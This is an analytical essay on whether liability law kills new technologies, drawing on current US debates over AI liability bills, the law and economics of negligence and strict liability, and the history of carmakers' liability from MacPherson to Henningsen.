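# Liability and the survival of new technologies: cars, aviation, online platforms and what they show about AI

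## The claim and the legal terms it rests on

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. In the United States, much of it comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation even if they have no contract with the defendant. Product liability is the part of tort law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm from defective products. American legislators, officials and AI companies disagree about how far people hurt by an AI system should be able to sue the company that built it, and both sides argue from older technologies. Supporters of lawsuits point out that carmakers and aircraft makers have faced them for generations and people still drive and fly, whereas online platforms grew up with legal protection from lawsuits, with results that many people regret. Opponents answer that this kind of protection is a large part of why platforms, and several other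 new industries, grew at all.

The strongest case for liability is that a firm that has to pay for the harm its products do will spend money on safety as long as a dollar of precaution prevents more than a dollar of harm. The argument also holds that the technology will survive, because a product worth more to its users than the harm it does can still sell at a price that covers that harm. Economic theory can address how firms respond to costs, but the claim that the technology survives is historical, and cars are the usual evidence for it.

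Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, appealed to that history when they introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm. Hawley compared AI to a toy car that breaks and injures a child. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin told the companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill for extending to AI "the same standards that already apply to cars, toys, or pharmaceuticals". Billen also called shielding social media companies under Section 230 a "critical mistake". That 1996 law bars most suits that treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The Transparency Coalition, which also endorsed the bill, pointed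 to 120 years of American law covering "everything from car brakes to aspirin at the drug store".

None of these endorsers offered evidence about how lawsuits affected carmaking, and they took the car's survival as known. Some have a stake in the answer. The American Association for Justice represents trial lawyers, and the Social Media Victims Law Center is a law firm that brings suits of this kind. But an AI company, Bria AI, also endorsed the bill, and its strategy chief valued it more for the clear standards it might set than for punishment after the fact.

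A year later the argument reached the Trump administration. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). David Sacks, who ran AI policy at the White House until March and now co-chairs a panel that advises the president on science, replied that the labs should slow down and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability," he wrote in a post quoted by Josh Marshall (*AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Talking Points Memo). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Wright,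 *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, 2026). The idea has support across party lines. Sacks told Bloomberg that he agreed about product liability with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, according to a Chinese report of the interview (凤凰网, *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头*, 2026).

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that by October Bessent and Sacks were arguing that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But nobody yet knows what those laws require. Eastland found few precedents on how careful a developer (the company that builds a model) has to be, or on when the deployer (the company or person that puts the model to use) is liable instead. Sacks also thinks the danger is smaller than Amodei does, and said of the fears, "I think this is becoming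 a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. The size of the danger matters because suing afterwards suits ordinary accidents far better than a disaster that leaves nobody able to pay.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wants AI companies to be liable but dislikes how Sacks uses the idea. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) complains that people on the "technolibertarian right" call for liability and then treat it as an argument against regulation. Aviation has both, and Marcus thinks commercial flying would not be safe without the regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, extended the point to cars, drugs and finance, which all have government standards and incident investigations alongside lawsuits.

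Marcus had met the argument before, at a Senate hearing in May 2023, when Hawley asked, "Why don’t we just let people sue you?" Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley answered that the threat of a suit is powerful in itself. That seems right, since firms act on what they expect to pay, but the threat is weak when the law is unclear. Marcus is a little unfair to Sacks, who told Bloomberg that transparency and audit rules would be acceptable if the auditors were truly independent. Still, his objection weakens arguments based on cars and aircraft. Those industries had safety regulators as well as lawsuits, so their record cannot show what lawsuits achieve alone.

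### What the AI companies asked for

Bessent describes the labs' request as an opponent would. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reported his remarks on CNBC, where he said the labs warn of a 10% chance of an "extinction-level event" and then say "Take the liability off of our hands". But Amodei asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broader request by AI companies to Congress and federal regulators, but this too was for an exemption from antitrust liability, so that they could slow down together. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to put an exemption into the defence bill. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris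 Lehane, said the company did not currently think a waiver was necessary.

Bessent conflated antitrust liability with liability for harming people. An antitrust waiver would let Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a pause without risking prosecution as a cartel, but a person harmed by a chatbot could sue either company as before.

The charge fits an earlier episode better. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Developers would qualify if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).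 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and backed another, SB 3261, that would make developers liable when a model causes a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

Sacks also worries about an approval process that displaces lawsuits, but it is harder to show that Amodei has proposed one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them under five headings: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Liability is not among the headings. But other people do propose regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

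### The opposing claim

One of them is Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who argues against broad liability in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. Ball says innovative technologies tend to be ones "whose tort liability exposure, for one reason or another, is limited". Ball's examples are the COVID vaccine, SpaceX's rocket launches, cell phone towers, and internet communications and social media, each of which has some form of liability waiver. Ride-sharing firms designed their business partly to limit their liability. Software is the most important example for the argument. It is hard to prove that an intangible good caused a physical injury, lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for a programmer, and developers disclaim the remaining liability in their terms of service. Ball regards software as the main driver of American growth for at least two decades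 and fears that tort liability could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt".

This list leaves out technologies that had a liability shield and failed, and those that did well without one. People who cite cars show the same survivorship bias, the error of judging a danger only by the cases that survived it. The waivers also differ a good deal. American law bars nearly all suits over COVID vaccines and sends the injured to a government compensation programme, while launch companies must carry insurance for harm to bystanders. Ball doubts that software's protection can or should last for AI, and does not conclude that AI should escape liability altogether. Ball would consider letting a regulator set standards in exchange for firm limits on suits. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much liability AI should face and in what form.

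### The legal terms, by way of a faulty brake

Suppose a carmaker sells a car to a dealer, who sells it to a driver. The brake fails and the car hits a cyclist, whose losses come to $3 million.

Under negligence, the maker is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. The cyclist has to show, for example, that the maker skipped an inspection that a careful firm would have carried out. If the maker inspected properly but still missed a defective brake, the cyclist loses. Under strict liability, the cyclist only has to show that the brake was defective when it left the factory and that the defect caused the crash, even if the maker was careful.

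A product can be "defective" in three ways. It has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's own plans, as when one brake hose has a crack. It has a design defect if the plans themselves are flawed, as when every brake hose on a car model runs too close to the exhaust and softens in the heat. It has a warning defect if people weren't told something they needed to know, such as that the brakes fade on long descents.

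Strict liability is stricter for some kinds of defect than for others. Since 1998 the Third Restatement of Torts, a guide for judges from the American Law Institute, has called for assessing designs by weighing risk against usefulness, which Hyperdimensional describes as closer to negligence. A cyclist hurt because of the overheated hose would typically have to argue that the maker could have routed it elsewhere at reasonable cost. The common remark that carmakers face strict liability is therefore true mainly of manufacturing defects, such as the cracked hose. Constantin notes that the European Union is extending strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

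Other rules limit a claim no matter how bad the brake was. The table assumes that the cyclist's case is otherwise good.

| Rule | How it works | What the maker pays the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Privity | Only the direct buyer, here the dealer, can sue the maker | Nothing |
| Immunity | A statute bars this class of suits altogether | Nothing |
| Safe harbour | The maker has protection on a condition, such as recalling the model within 30 days of the first report | Nothing if it met the condition, $3 million if it did not |
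| Liability cap | The law sets a maximum, say $1 million | $1 million |
| Statute of repose | Liability ends a fixed time after the sale, say 12 years | $3 million if the brake fails in year 11, nothing in year 13 |

Privity is an old rule that American courts have since abandoned for injuries of this sort. The other rules are still available, and they affect a maker's incentives very differently. Immunity removes liability for a bad brake, leaving only reputation and regulation as reasons to fix it. A cap reduces the largest awards but still makes the maker pay for most crashes. A statute of repose cuts off the liability tail, a manufacturer's continuing exposure to suits over products sold long ago, which is most burdensome for firms whose products last for decades. The effect of a safe harbour depends almost entirely on how demanding its condition is. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro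 University, told Munis that SB 3444 asked very little of developers "in exchange" for near-total protection, since the bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it.

The maker's insurer may pay the cyclist instead of the maker. Liability insurance replaces an unpredictable judgment with a yearly premium. Makers have a stronger incentive to improve safety if insurers charge more to those whose brakes fail than if every maker pays the same. If insurers refuse cover, makers may leave the market before any court has ruled against them. A small maker without cover may also be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets and insurance are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. The cyclist with a $3 million claim could then collect only what the bankrupt firm has left. The driver may also share the blame, perhaps for ignoring a warning light, which raises the same issue as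 the dispute over AI developers and deployers.

### Four meanings of "killed"

Whether liability kills a technology depends on what "kills" means. It can mean that a firm fails, as when court judgments over a faulty brake bankrupt a carmaker. Buyers lose little in that case if other companies make good cars.

Liability can end a single product, as when a carmaker withdraws a model. If the model had bad brakes, this is the result liability is meant to produce. The withdrawal is a loss only if the car did more good than harm, and the withdrawal alone doesn't show whether it did.

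An industry's output can collapse, with all the makers together selling far fewer cars. Most people probably have this in mind, and it appears in sales figures, though a recession or a jump in fuel prices can cause the same drop.

Liability can also slow innovation. Carmakers might keep selling cars but stop trying new kinds of brake, because an unfamiliar design could bring lawsuits that the old one does not. Patents, research spending and the number of new firms give only some idea of this effect, because nobody can count the designs that engineers never started.

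People who cite cars and people who cite software mostly mean different things when they talk about liability killing a technology. People still drive, which is evidence that the car industry kept up its output, but lawsuits may have slowed its improvement. Ball's warning is about innovation, so a healthy car market does not refute it. A few bankrupt AI companies or withdrawn chatbots would not confirm it either, if the remaining companies kept releasing better models.

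## What economic theory predicts about liability and innovation

The standard economic model of liability mostly supports holding firms liable. In the model, a firm that must pay for the harm it causes abandons a product only if the product does more harm than good. But the model assumes that courts make no mistakes and that going to court costs nothing, and the better arguments against liability depend on relaxing assumptions like these.

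### How much care is worth taking

Suppose a firm makes space heaters. A few of them start fires, and each fire does $20,000 of damage to a neighbour's home. The firm can prevent some of the fires by fitting safety parts. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field by a Harvard law professor, writes x for spending on care and p(x) for the probability of an accident. That probability falls as spending rises, though each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before. If an accident does harm H, the total cost of the risk is

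x + p(x)H

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. Say the heater firm has three options.

| Safety spending per heater (x) | Chance of a fire, p(x) | Expected harm, p(x)H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $20 | $20 |
| $5 (a cut-off switch) | 1 in 4,000 | $5 | $10 |
| $9 (the switch and a second sensor) | 1 in 5,000 | $4 | $13 |

The switch is worth fitting. The sensor costs another $4 and prevents only $1 of harm, so the firm should leave it out, even though some heaters will then start fires that the sensor could have prevented.

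Under strict liability the firm pays for every fire, so it bears the full total in the last column. It fits the switch to save money, and the court only has to measure the damage. Under negligence the court also has to decide how much care was enough. Learned Hand, an American appeals judge, gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge carrying flour had broken loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sunk. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of preventing it (B). The owner is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand thought it fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour,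 so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Economists apply the Hand formula to one precaution at a time. The switch costs $5 and prevents $15 of expected harm, so a firm that leaves it out is negligent and must pay for the fires its heaters cause, an average of $20 a heater. If the firm fits the switch, it pays only the $5 for the part, because it is not liable for the fires that still happen. It will therefore fit the switch, as it would under strict liability.

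### Why only strict liability limits the activity

The two rules differ over who pays for those remaining fires. If a heater costs $60 to make, a careful firm can sell it for $65 under negligence, because the neighbours bear the remaining $5 of expected harm. Under strict liability the price is $70. Somebody who would pay $67 for a heater therefore buys one under negligence, although it costs society $70. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, developed this distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Under negligence, for example, a careful driver pays nothing towards the risk of an extra journey.

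The error is small for heaters but serious for activities that stay dangerous even when people take due care, because the price doesn't include the harm that remains. Courts could in principle ask whether a firm should have made fewer heaters, but they would struggle to work out the right number. They also struggle to judge precautions they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Strict liability gives people a reason to take those precautions too.

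Under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have no financial reason to be careful. Courts can partly correct this by refusing damages to careless victims, but that doesn't control how often careful victims expose themselves to the risk. Shavell notes that no rule based only on how careful each side is can lead both sides to engage in the risky activity the right amount. This matters for products such as small aircraft, whose users have a large influence on safety.

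### When liability raises a price, changes a design or ends a sale

Suppose buyers value a heater at $100, and three versions of it are subject to strict liability. Each costs $60 to make before any safety spending and would sell for $60 without liability.

| Expected harm per heater | Price under strict liability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $20, with no way to reduce it | $80 | The price rises and the heater still sells |
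| $20, or $5 with a $5 switch | $70 | The firm changes the design and the heater still sells |
| $50, with no way to reduce it | $110 | Nobody buys it |

The third heater should disappear from the market. It is worth $40 more to its buyer than it costs to make, but it does $50 of harm to the neighbours, so each sale leaves society $10 worse off. In this model, liability eliminates only products whose harm exceeds their value to buyers minus the cost of making them. Real buyers differ, and a few might pay $120 for the dangerous heater. Sales would then shrink to those buyers, which is also the right result.

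If the fires hurt only the owners and not their neighbours, and the owners knew the risk, they would add the expected harm to the price themselves and choose the heater with the switch, so liability would change nothing. Even without liability, users who learn of a danger can push a whole industry towards safer designs. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose in CT brain scans. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, courts cleared the scanner makers because hospitals had set the machines up wrongly, but the makers still revived a long-shelved technique that could cut doses by 80 to 90% in some uses.

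Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, conclude that suits by customers often do too little good to justify their cost, at least for widely sold products that regulators and buyers already watch closely. They accept that the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures strangers, who cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. Zipursky and Goldberg replied that this argument fell far short of proof and ignored several benefits of liability, and that the case for some form of product liability is "really quite easy". Both sides could be right about different products, since buyers can find out much more about a popular car than about something that went on sale last month.

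### How liability can end a product worth having

Suppose a heater with a thinner margin is worth $100, costs $60 to make and does $35 of harm that nobody knows how to prevent. Society gains $5 from each one, so any rule that charges the maker more than $5 beyond that harm will drive a worthwhile product off the market.

Legal costs can easily do that. Polinsky and Shavell estimate that the American system spends about a dollar on lawyers and administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. In their worked example, the manufacturer's legal costs are 40 cents per dollar of harm. At that rate the heater maker needs another $14 and has to charge $109. Damages above the true harm have the same effect, and awards only 20% too high would by themselves raise the heater's price to $102. Some awards above the harm are justified, however. Shavell points out that if only half of the victims sue,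 courts have to double the damages to make the firm pay for all the harm its fires cause.

The earlier heater, the one with the switch, is much harder to drive off the market. It costs $65 to make and does $5 of harm, so the firm's expected liability would have to exceed seven times the true harm before the price passed $100. Whether lawsuits will destroy an industry therefore depends partly on how thin its margins are.

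Court error matters most under negligence. A firm that fitted the switch should owe nothing, but a court may misjudge what the firm did or what it should have done. Firms respond by taking more care than is worthwhile, to reduce the risk of a mistaken verdict. Random error is less of a problem under strict liability, because a large firm can absorb awards that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low if they are right on average.

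Some benefits never reach the innovator. Suppose rivals copy the thin-margin heater so quickly that its inventor can charge only $90 for something worth $100. The inventor pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it gives up if the cost is $95. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, add court error to this problem. Their example is a company deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. The plant would give the country some energy independence, which the company cannot charge for. The design is safe without extra precautions, but after an accident a court might wrongly decide that the company should have taken them. Together, these problems may lead the company not to build the plant.

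The two economists propose that a regulator classify designs in advance and limit liability for those it judges safe. The right limit depends on what happens when the regulator is wrong. Meeting the standard should end liability altogether only if the activity is worth having even when firms are careless. The economists think this might be true of some drugs with very high benefits, but not of cars or aeroplanes. Their model also assumes that the government cannot subsidise firms. If it could, it might pay directly for the benefits that the market does not reward, without weakening firms' incentives to take care.

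A firm with a liability tail must also pay for harm from products it sold in the past. Suppose the heater firm sold 100,000 heaters without the switch each year for ten years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire in any year. About 100 of the million heaters will start fires annually, at a cost of $2 million. If the firm now sells only 10,000 heaters a year, that comes to $200 for each new heater.

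In theory the tail should not affect the new price, because the firm owes the $2 million whether or not it sells another heater. A newcomer with no old heaters to answer for can still sell at $70. But if the old firm set nothing aside, it can pay only from current sales and may go bankrupt. Buyers lose little if the newcomer can take over quickly, but much more if a replacement would need years to build a factory and get its designs approved. The risk of bankruptcy is greatest when courts extend liability after the sale, because the original price could not have covered a duty that did not yet exist.

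Losing insurance can also drive a good product off the market. Suppose a company worth $2 million makes heaters, and each year there is a 1 in 200 chance that one burns down an apartment block and leaves the company owing $2 million. The expected cost is $10,000 a year, and an insured firm can add a premium of roughly that size to its prices. If insurers can't estimate the odds and refuse cover, the owners risk losing the whole company every year. Some will choose to leave the market, while a firm with hardly any assets has little to lose by staying. The loss of insurance can therefore drive out the firms best able to pay damages. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, warn that in the early years of AI an insurance market may be poorly developed or missing.

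They also describe the clearest case of a supplier with tiny sales and a large liability risk. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 under many lawsuits, and patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont won every case, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants, which seems the only sensible choice, since no realistic price on such small sales could cover those legal costs.

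In principle, a supplier could charge customers more if their products are dangerous. Brookings describes a theory by Hay and Spier that suppliers should cover what a bankrupt manufacturer cannot pay, provided they can tell safe manufacturers from unsafe ones. DuPont sold general-purpose materials to many industries and had no cheap way to judge an implant's safety, so it refused safe customers along with dangerous ones. The courts decided every one of these cases correctly, but the cost of litigation still cut off the supply.

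### Firms that cannot pay

Patients turned to DuPont because Vitek was judgment-proof, and this problem makes liability too weak. A firm cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are A, it minimises

x + p(x) · min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident exactly like one that costs $30,000. The same paper imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

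Suppose an accident at the utility would cost $2 billion, and a $5 million safety system would cut its probability from 1% to 0.5%. The system would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth installing from society's point of view. But under strict liability it would save the utility only 0.5% of its $100 million in assets, or $500,000, so the utility leaves it out. The utility would need assets of $1 billion for the system to pay for itself.

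A negligence rule works better here. A utility that installs the system is not liable for an accident, so it weighs the $5 million cost against the full 1% chance of losing all its assets. Assets of $500 million are then enough to make the system worth installing. The $100 million utility still skips it, and may also build a plant that should not be built, because it expects to pay for so little of the damage. A liability cap has a similar effect on a rich firm.

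This affects which firms bring new products to market, because liability gives a price advantage to firms that can't pay damages. A heater company with no assets can leave out the switch and sell at $60, while a solvent competitor has to charge $70.

Companies that could cause more harm than they can pay for also have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 in assets buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but an asset requirement also shuts out some small firms whose products would do more good than harm. Compulsory insurance can weaken a firm's reasons to take precautions if the insurer cannot observe them. For example, a utility has less reason to train its operators well if its insurer cannot tell how well they are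 trained.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favours requiring the companies that build the most advanced AI models to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude, preferably through one specialised insurer that the companies own together. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which may explain the enthusiasm for insurance, but accepts that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's monitoring outweighs the carelessness that cover encourages.

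### How liability can encourage innovation

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show that liability can push research in either direction. A technology earns the firm a profit b before liability, has a probability r of injuring someone, and costs the firm H when it does. (H here includes the chance and expense of a lawsuit, so it can differ from the victim's loss.) Its net profit is b − rH. A firm choosing whether to replace an old technology (O) with a new one (N) puts in research effort equal to the gain it expects:

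(b<sub>N</sub> − b<sub>O</sub>) + (r<sub>O</sub> − r<sub>N</sub>)H

The second part is positive if the new technology is safer. Suppose nobody has yet invented the heater's cut-off switch and, as before, only the neighbours are at risk. Buyers will not pay extra to protect the neighbours, so without liability the switch would cost the firm $5 a heater and earn it nothing, and the firm has no reason to develop one. With liability, the switch would also save the firm $15 a heater in expected damages, a net gain of $10, so the firm starts trying to develop one.

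Under the same formula, liability discourages riskier inventions. Suppose a more powerful heater adds $8 of profit and $12 of expected harm. The firm gains $8 by developing it without liability but loses $4 with liability, so liability leads it to drop the project. Society is better off if the extra profit reflects the full benefit, so evidence that liability stopped some research does not by itself prove that anyone was worse off. If the heater added $50 of profit, the firm would develop it with or without liability. Liability mostly affects inventions that are only slightly better than what people already have.

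A harder case is a new product that is probably safer but whose risks nobody can estimate. Brookings notes that courts judge such a product with hindsight, and that firms may struggle to predict the verdict. A firm may then stay with an older design whose liability it can predict, even if the new one would hurt fewer people.

Liability can also help a new product find buyers. Suppose now that the fires hurt the heater's owner. If buyers know the average risk but can't tell one maker's heaters from another's, without liability a maker that adds the $5 switch can't charge for it, so nobody adds it. Liability gives every maker a reason to fit the switch, and buyers can rely on that without inspecting the heaters.

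Liability helps even more when buyers overestimate the danger of a new product. Suppose a heater with the switch is worth $100 to buyers and does $5 of expected harm, but they believe it does $45. Without liability the price is $65, so the heater seems to cost $110 in total and nobody buys it. Under strict liability the price is $70 and the maker compensates anyone the heater injures. Buyers who trust that promise no longer need to know the risk, so they buy the heater.

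The maker could offer the same promise voluntarily, as a warranty. Either way, the promise is worth only what the firm can pay, and money is poor compensation for a death. Legal costs also reduce the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell calculate, for a simple demand curve, that correcting buyers' beliefs through the price is worth these costs only if buyers underestimate the risk by more than half or overestimate it by more than 100%. They doubt that buyers of widely sold products often misjudge the risk that badly. Buyers of an unfamiliar technology may well do so, and the people in the heater example overestimate the risk by 800%.

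## Cars: liability that arrived in stages

American carmakers' liability was narrow at first and broadened decades later. By 1916 a motorist in New York could sue a manufacturer for carelessly selling a car with a bad part. But courts rarely held a company responsible for a car's design before the 1950s, and they didn't begin to consider how well the car protected people in a crash until the late 1960s. By then Americans had about 100 million motor vehicles. In the meantime, the law had made drivers responsible for most accident costs, which many of them could not pay.

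Federal statistics on registrations and road deaths show how large the industry was at each step.

| Year | Legal change | Registered vehicles | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | *MacPherson* lets a car's user sue its maker for negligence | 3.6 million | No reliable figure |
| 1927 | Massachusetts makes car owners insure | 23 million | About 16 |
| 1960 | *Henningsen* makes a maker pay without proof of carelessness | 74 million | 5.1 |
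| 1966 | Congress authorises federal safety standards | 94 million | 5.5 |
| 1968 | *Larsen* extends liability to injuries that a car's design makes worse | 101 million | 5.2 |
| 1981 | An appeals court upholds punitive damages over the Ford Pinto | 158 million | 3.2 |
| 2000 | *Geier* blocks some suits that conflict with federal standards | 221 million | 1.5 |

### Who could sue over a broken wheel

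The usual history starts with the privity rule, which would have left an injured driver with no claim against the manufacturer because carmakers sold to dealers. Donald MacPherson was riding in his Buick when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and there was evidence that Buick had not carried out a reasonable inspection, which would have found the bad wood. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Cardozo (1916) held for New York's highest court that MacPherson could sue Buick despite the privity rule.

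Cardozo reasoned that a maker owes care to a product's users if the product is almost sure to endanger life when carelessly made, and if the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again. The car easily met both conditions, since Buick had built it to go fast, given it seats for three people, and sold it to a dealer. Under the privity rule, Buick would have owed care only to the dealer, who was about the only person certain not to use the car.

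The ruling still required proof of negligence, so a careful company had a defence. The historian Sally Clarke, in *Final Inspection of 1939 Chevrolets, Flint, Michigan*, says Cardozo's message to carmakers was that their best defence in court was evidence of tests and inspections. The economic model predicts roughly that response under a negligence rule.

Lahav's *A Revisionist History of Products Liability* disputes how new this was. After reviewing reported state cases from 1850 to 1916, Lahav concluded that privity had never been the general rule for consumer goods. In 1911, for example, Kentucky's highest court let Lucy Shaffer sue Olds after the rear seat of a car came loose and threw her off. A federal appeals court ruled the other way in a 1915 case about a Cadillac wheel, and so did Oklahoma's highest court in a case about a Ford wheel a few months after *MacPherson*. But Lahav found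 no case before 1916 in which a state court used privity to reject a claim over a defective car.

If Lahav is right, carmakers never had reliable immunity, which helps people who cite cars in favour of liability. But the evidence comes only from appeals, so it shows what judges allowed and gives little indication of how many people sued or how much carmakers paid. The law also took time to settle after Cardozo's opinion. Van Detta, in *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), argues that New York's intermediate appeals court slowed the opinion's effect.

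### The driver's bill

Some early car lawsuits were brought against drivers by people who had fallen from carriages when a passing car frightened the horse. These suits, like many others of the time, did not involve manufacturers. In 1936 the future president Richard Nixon noted in *Changing Rules of Liability in Automobile Accident Litigation* that courts nearly always insisted they were applying the rules of the horse-and-buggy days, even as they built up a large body of law shaped by cars. Drivers owed other people reasonable care, and anyone a driver hit had to prove that the driver had not taken it.

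This was a poor way to pay for a large number of injuries. Americans bought more than 3.7 million new cars in 1925, and half of all households owned one by the end of the decade, according to *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* (Gifford, 2018), a history of how machines changed injury law. About 33,000 people died in car accidents in 1930. Few drivers could afford to compensate someone they had disabled, and only 27% of registered cars had liability insurance in 1929. A committee based at Columbia University reported in 1932 that people permanently disabled by uninsured cars received nothing in 79% of cases, compared with 4% when the car was insured.

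Holding drivers liable instead of manufacturers might in principle make no difference if buyers expect to pay for accidents or insurance, because they will count that as part of the cost of a car. But nearly three-quarters of cars in 1929 were uninsured, and most of their owners had too little money to fear a large judgment, which made them judgment-proof in the sense of the economic model. Cars therefore became a mass product while their price left out much of the harm they did, and the people they hit bore that cost.

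Massachusetts was the first state to require liability insurance, refusing from 1927 to register a car unless the owner had it. Other states preferred weaker "financial responsibility" laws, which let owners show by other means that they could pay. Gifford counts 29 jurisdictions with such laws by 1935. New York did not make insurance compulsory until 1956, but by 2018 every state except one had done so. Even where insurance is compulsory, many victims can in practice collect no more than the policy limit.

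Shill (2020) argues that American law still moves the costs of driving onto people who don't drive, through injury law and through tax, land-use, traffic and environmental rules. Shill accepts that Americans also like cars for their convenience. But if even part of the argument is right, cars today are a weak example of a technology that thrives without outsiders paying for the harm it does.

Drivers' liability has also become routine. Gifford reports that car accidents produce about three-quarters of all the compensation paid in American injury claims. Adjusters and lawyers settle most of these claims by formula, often for three times the victim's medical bills, and pay something even when the case for fault is weak. *When Cars Crash*, a 2018 article by the Stanford law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, puts the average award for plaintiffs who win at trial at only $16,000, according to a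 review in Jotwell, an online law journal. Most of the liability for car accidents therefore falls on drivers and their insurers rather than on carmakers.

Some states adopted "no-fault" insurance. A driver's own policy pays medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whoever caused the crash, and only the more seriously injured can sue for pain and suffering. More than two dozen states had adopted some version by 1976. None has done so since, and several have repealed theirs, partly because the promised savings never came. No-fault laws also offer a rare chance to measure what happens when drivers face less liability. In 2001, David Loughran of RAND, a research institute, found no clear effect on accidents. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia later compared states from 1970 to 1998 and estimated that the laws raised road deaths by about 6%. The question is still open, and it concerns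 how people drive rather than how companies build cars.

### From broken promises to strict liability

For decades after *MacPherson*, a motorist who could not prove carelessness usually had to base a lawsuit on a promise about the car. In the 1930s, one car owner recovered damages for an injury from a jagged seam because Hudson had advertised a "seamless steel roof". Another won because Ford had advertised windows that would not shatter. *Manufacturer's Liability for Defective Automobile Design* (1967), a law review comment, treats these as cases about advertising more than about design.

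The larger change came from a case about a Plymouth that Claus Henningsen bought from a New Jersey dealer. The car crashed while his wife, Helen, was driving it. Something in the steering had probably failed, but nobody could establish what. The trial judge dismissed the negligence claims and let the jury decide only whether Chrysler and the dealer had breached an implied warranty, a promise of basic fitness that the law reads into a sale. The jury found against both, and in 1960 the state's highest court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Justice Francis.

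Chrysler had tried to avoid this with a printed contract that promised only to replace defective parts, for 90 days or 4,000 miles, and disclaimed everything else. The other large manufacturers used the same form, so a buyer could not shop around for better terms. The court refused to enforce the disclaimer. Odgers explains in *Sales* that the court also extended the warranty beyond the buyer to family members and to anyone else using the car with the buyer's consent. Helen Henningsen could therefore recover damages from a company she had never dealt with, without showing that it had been careless.

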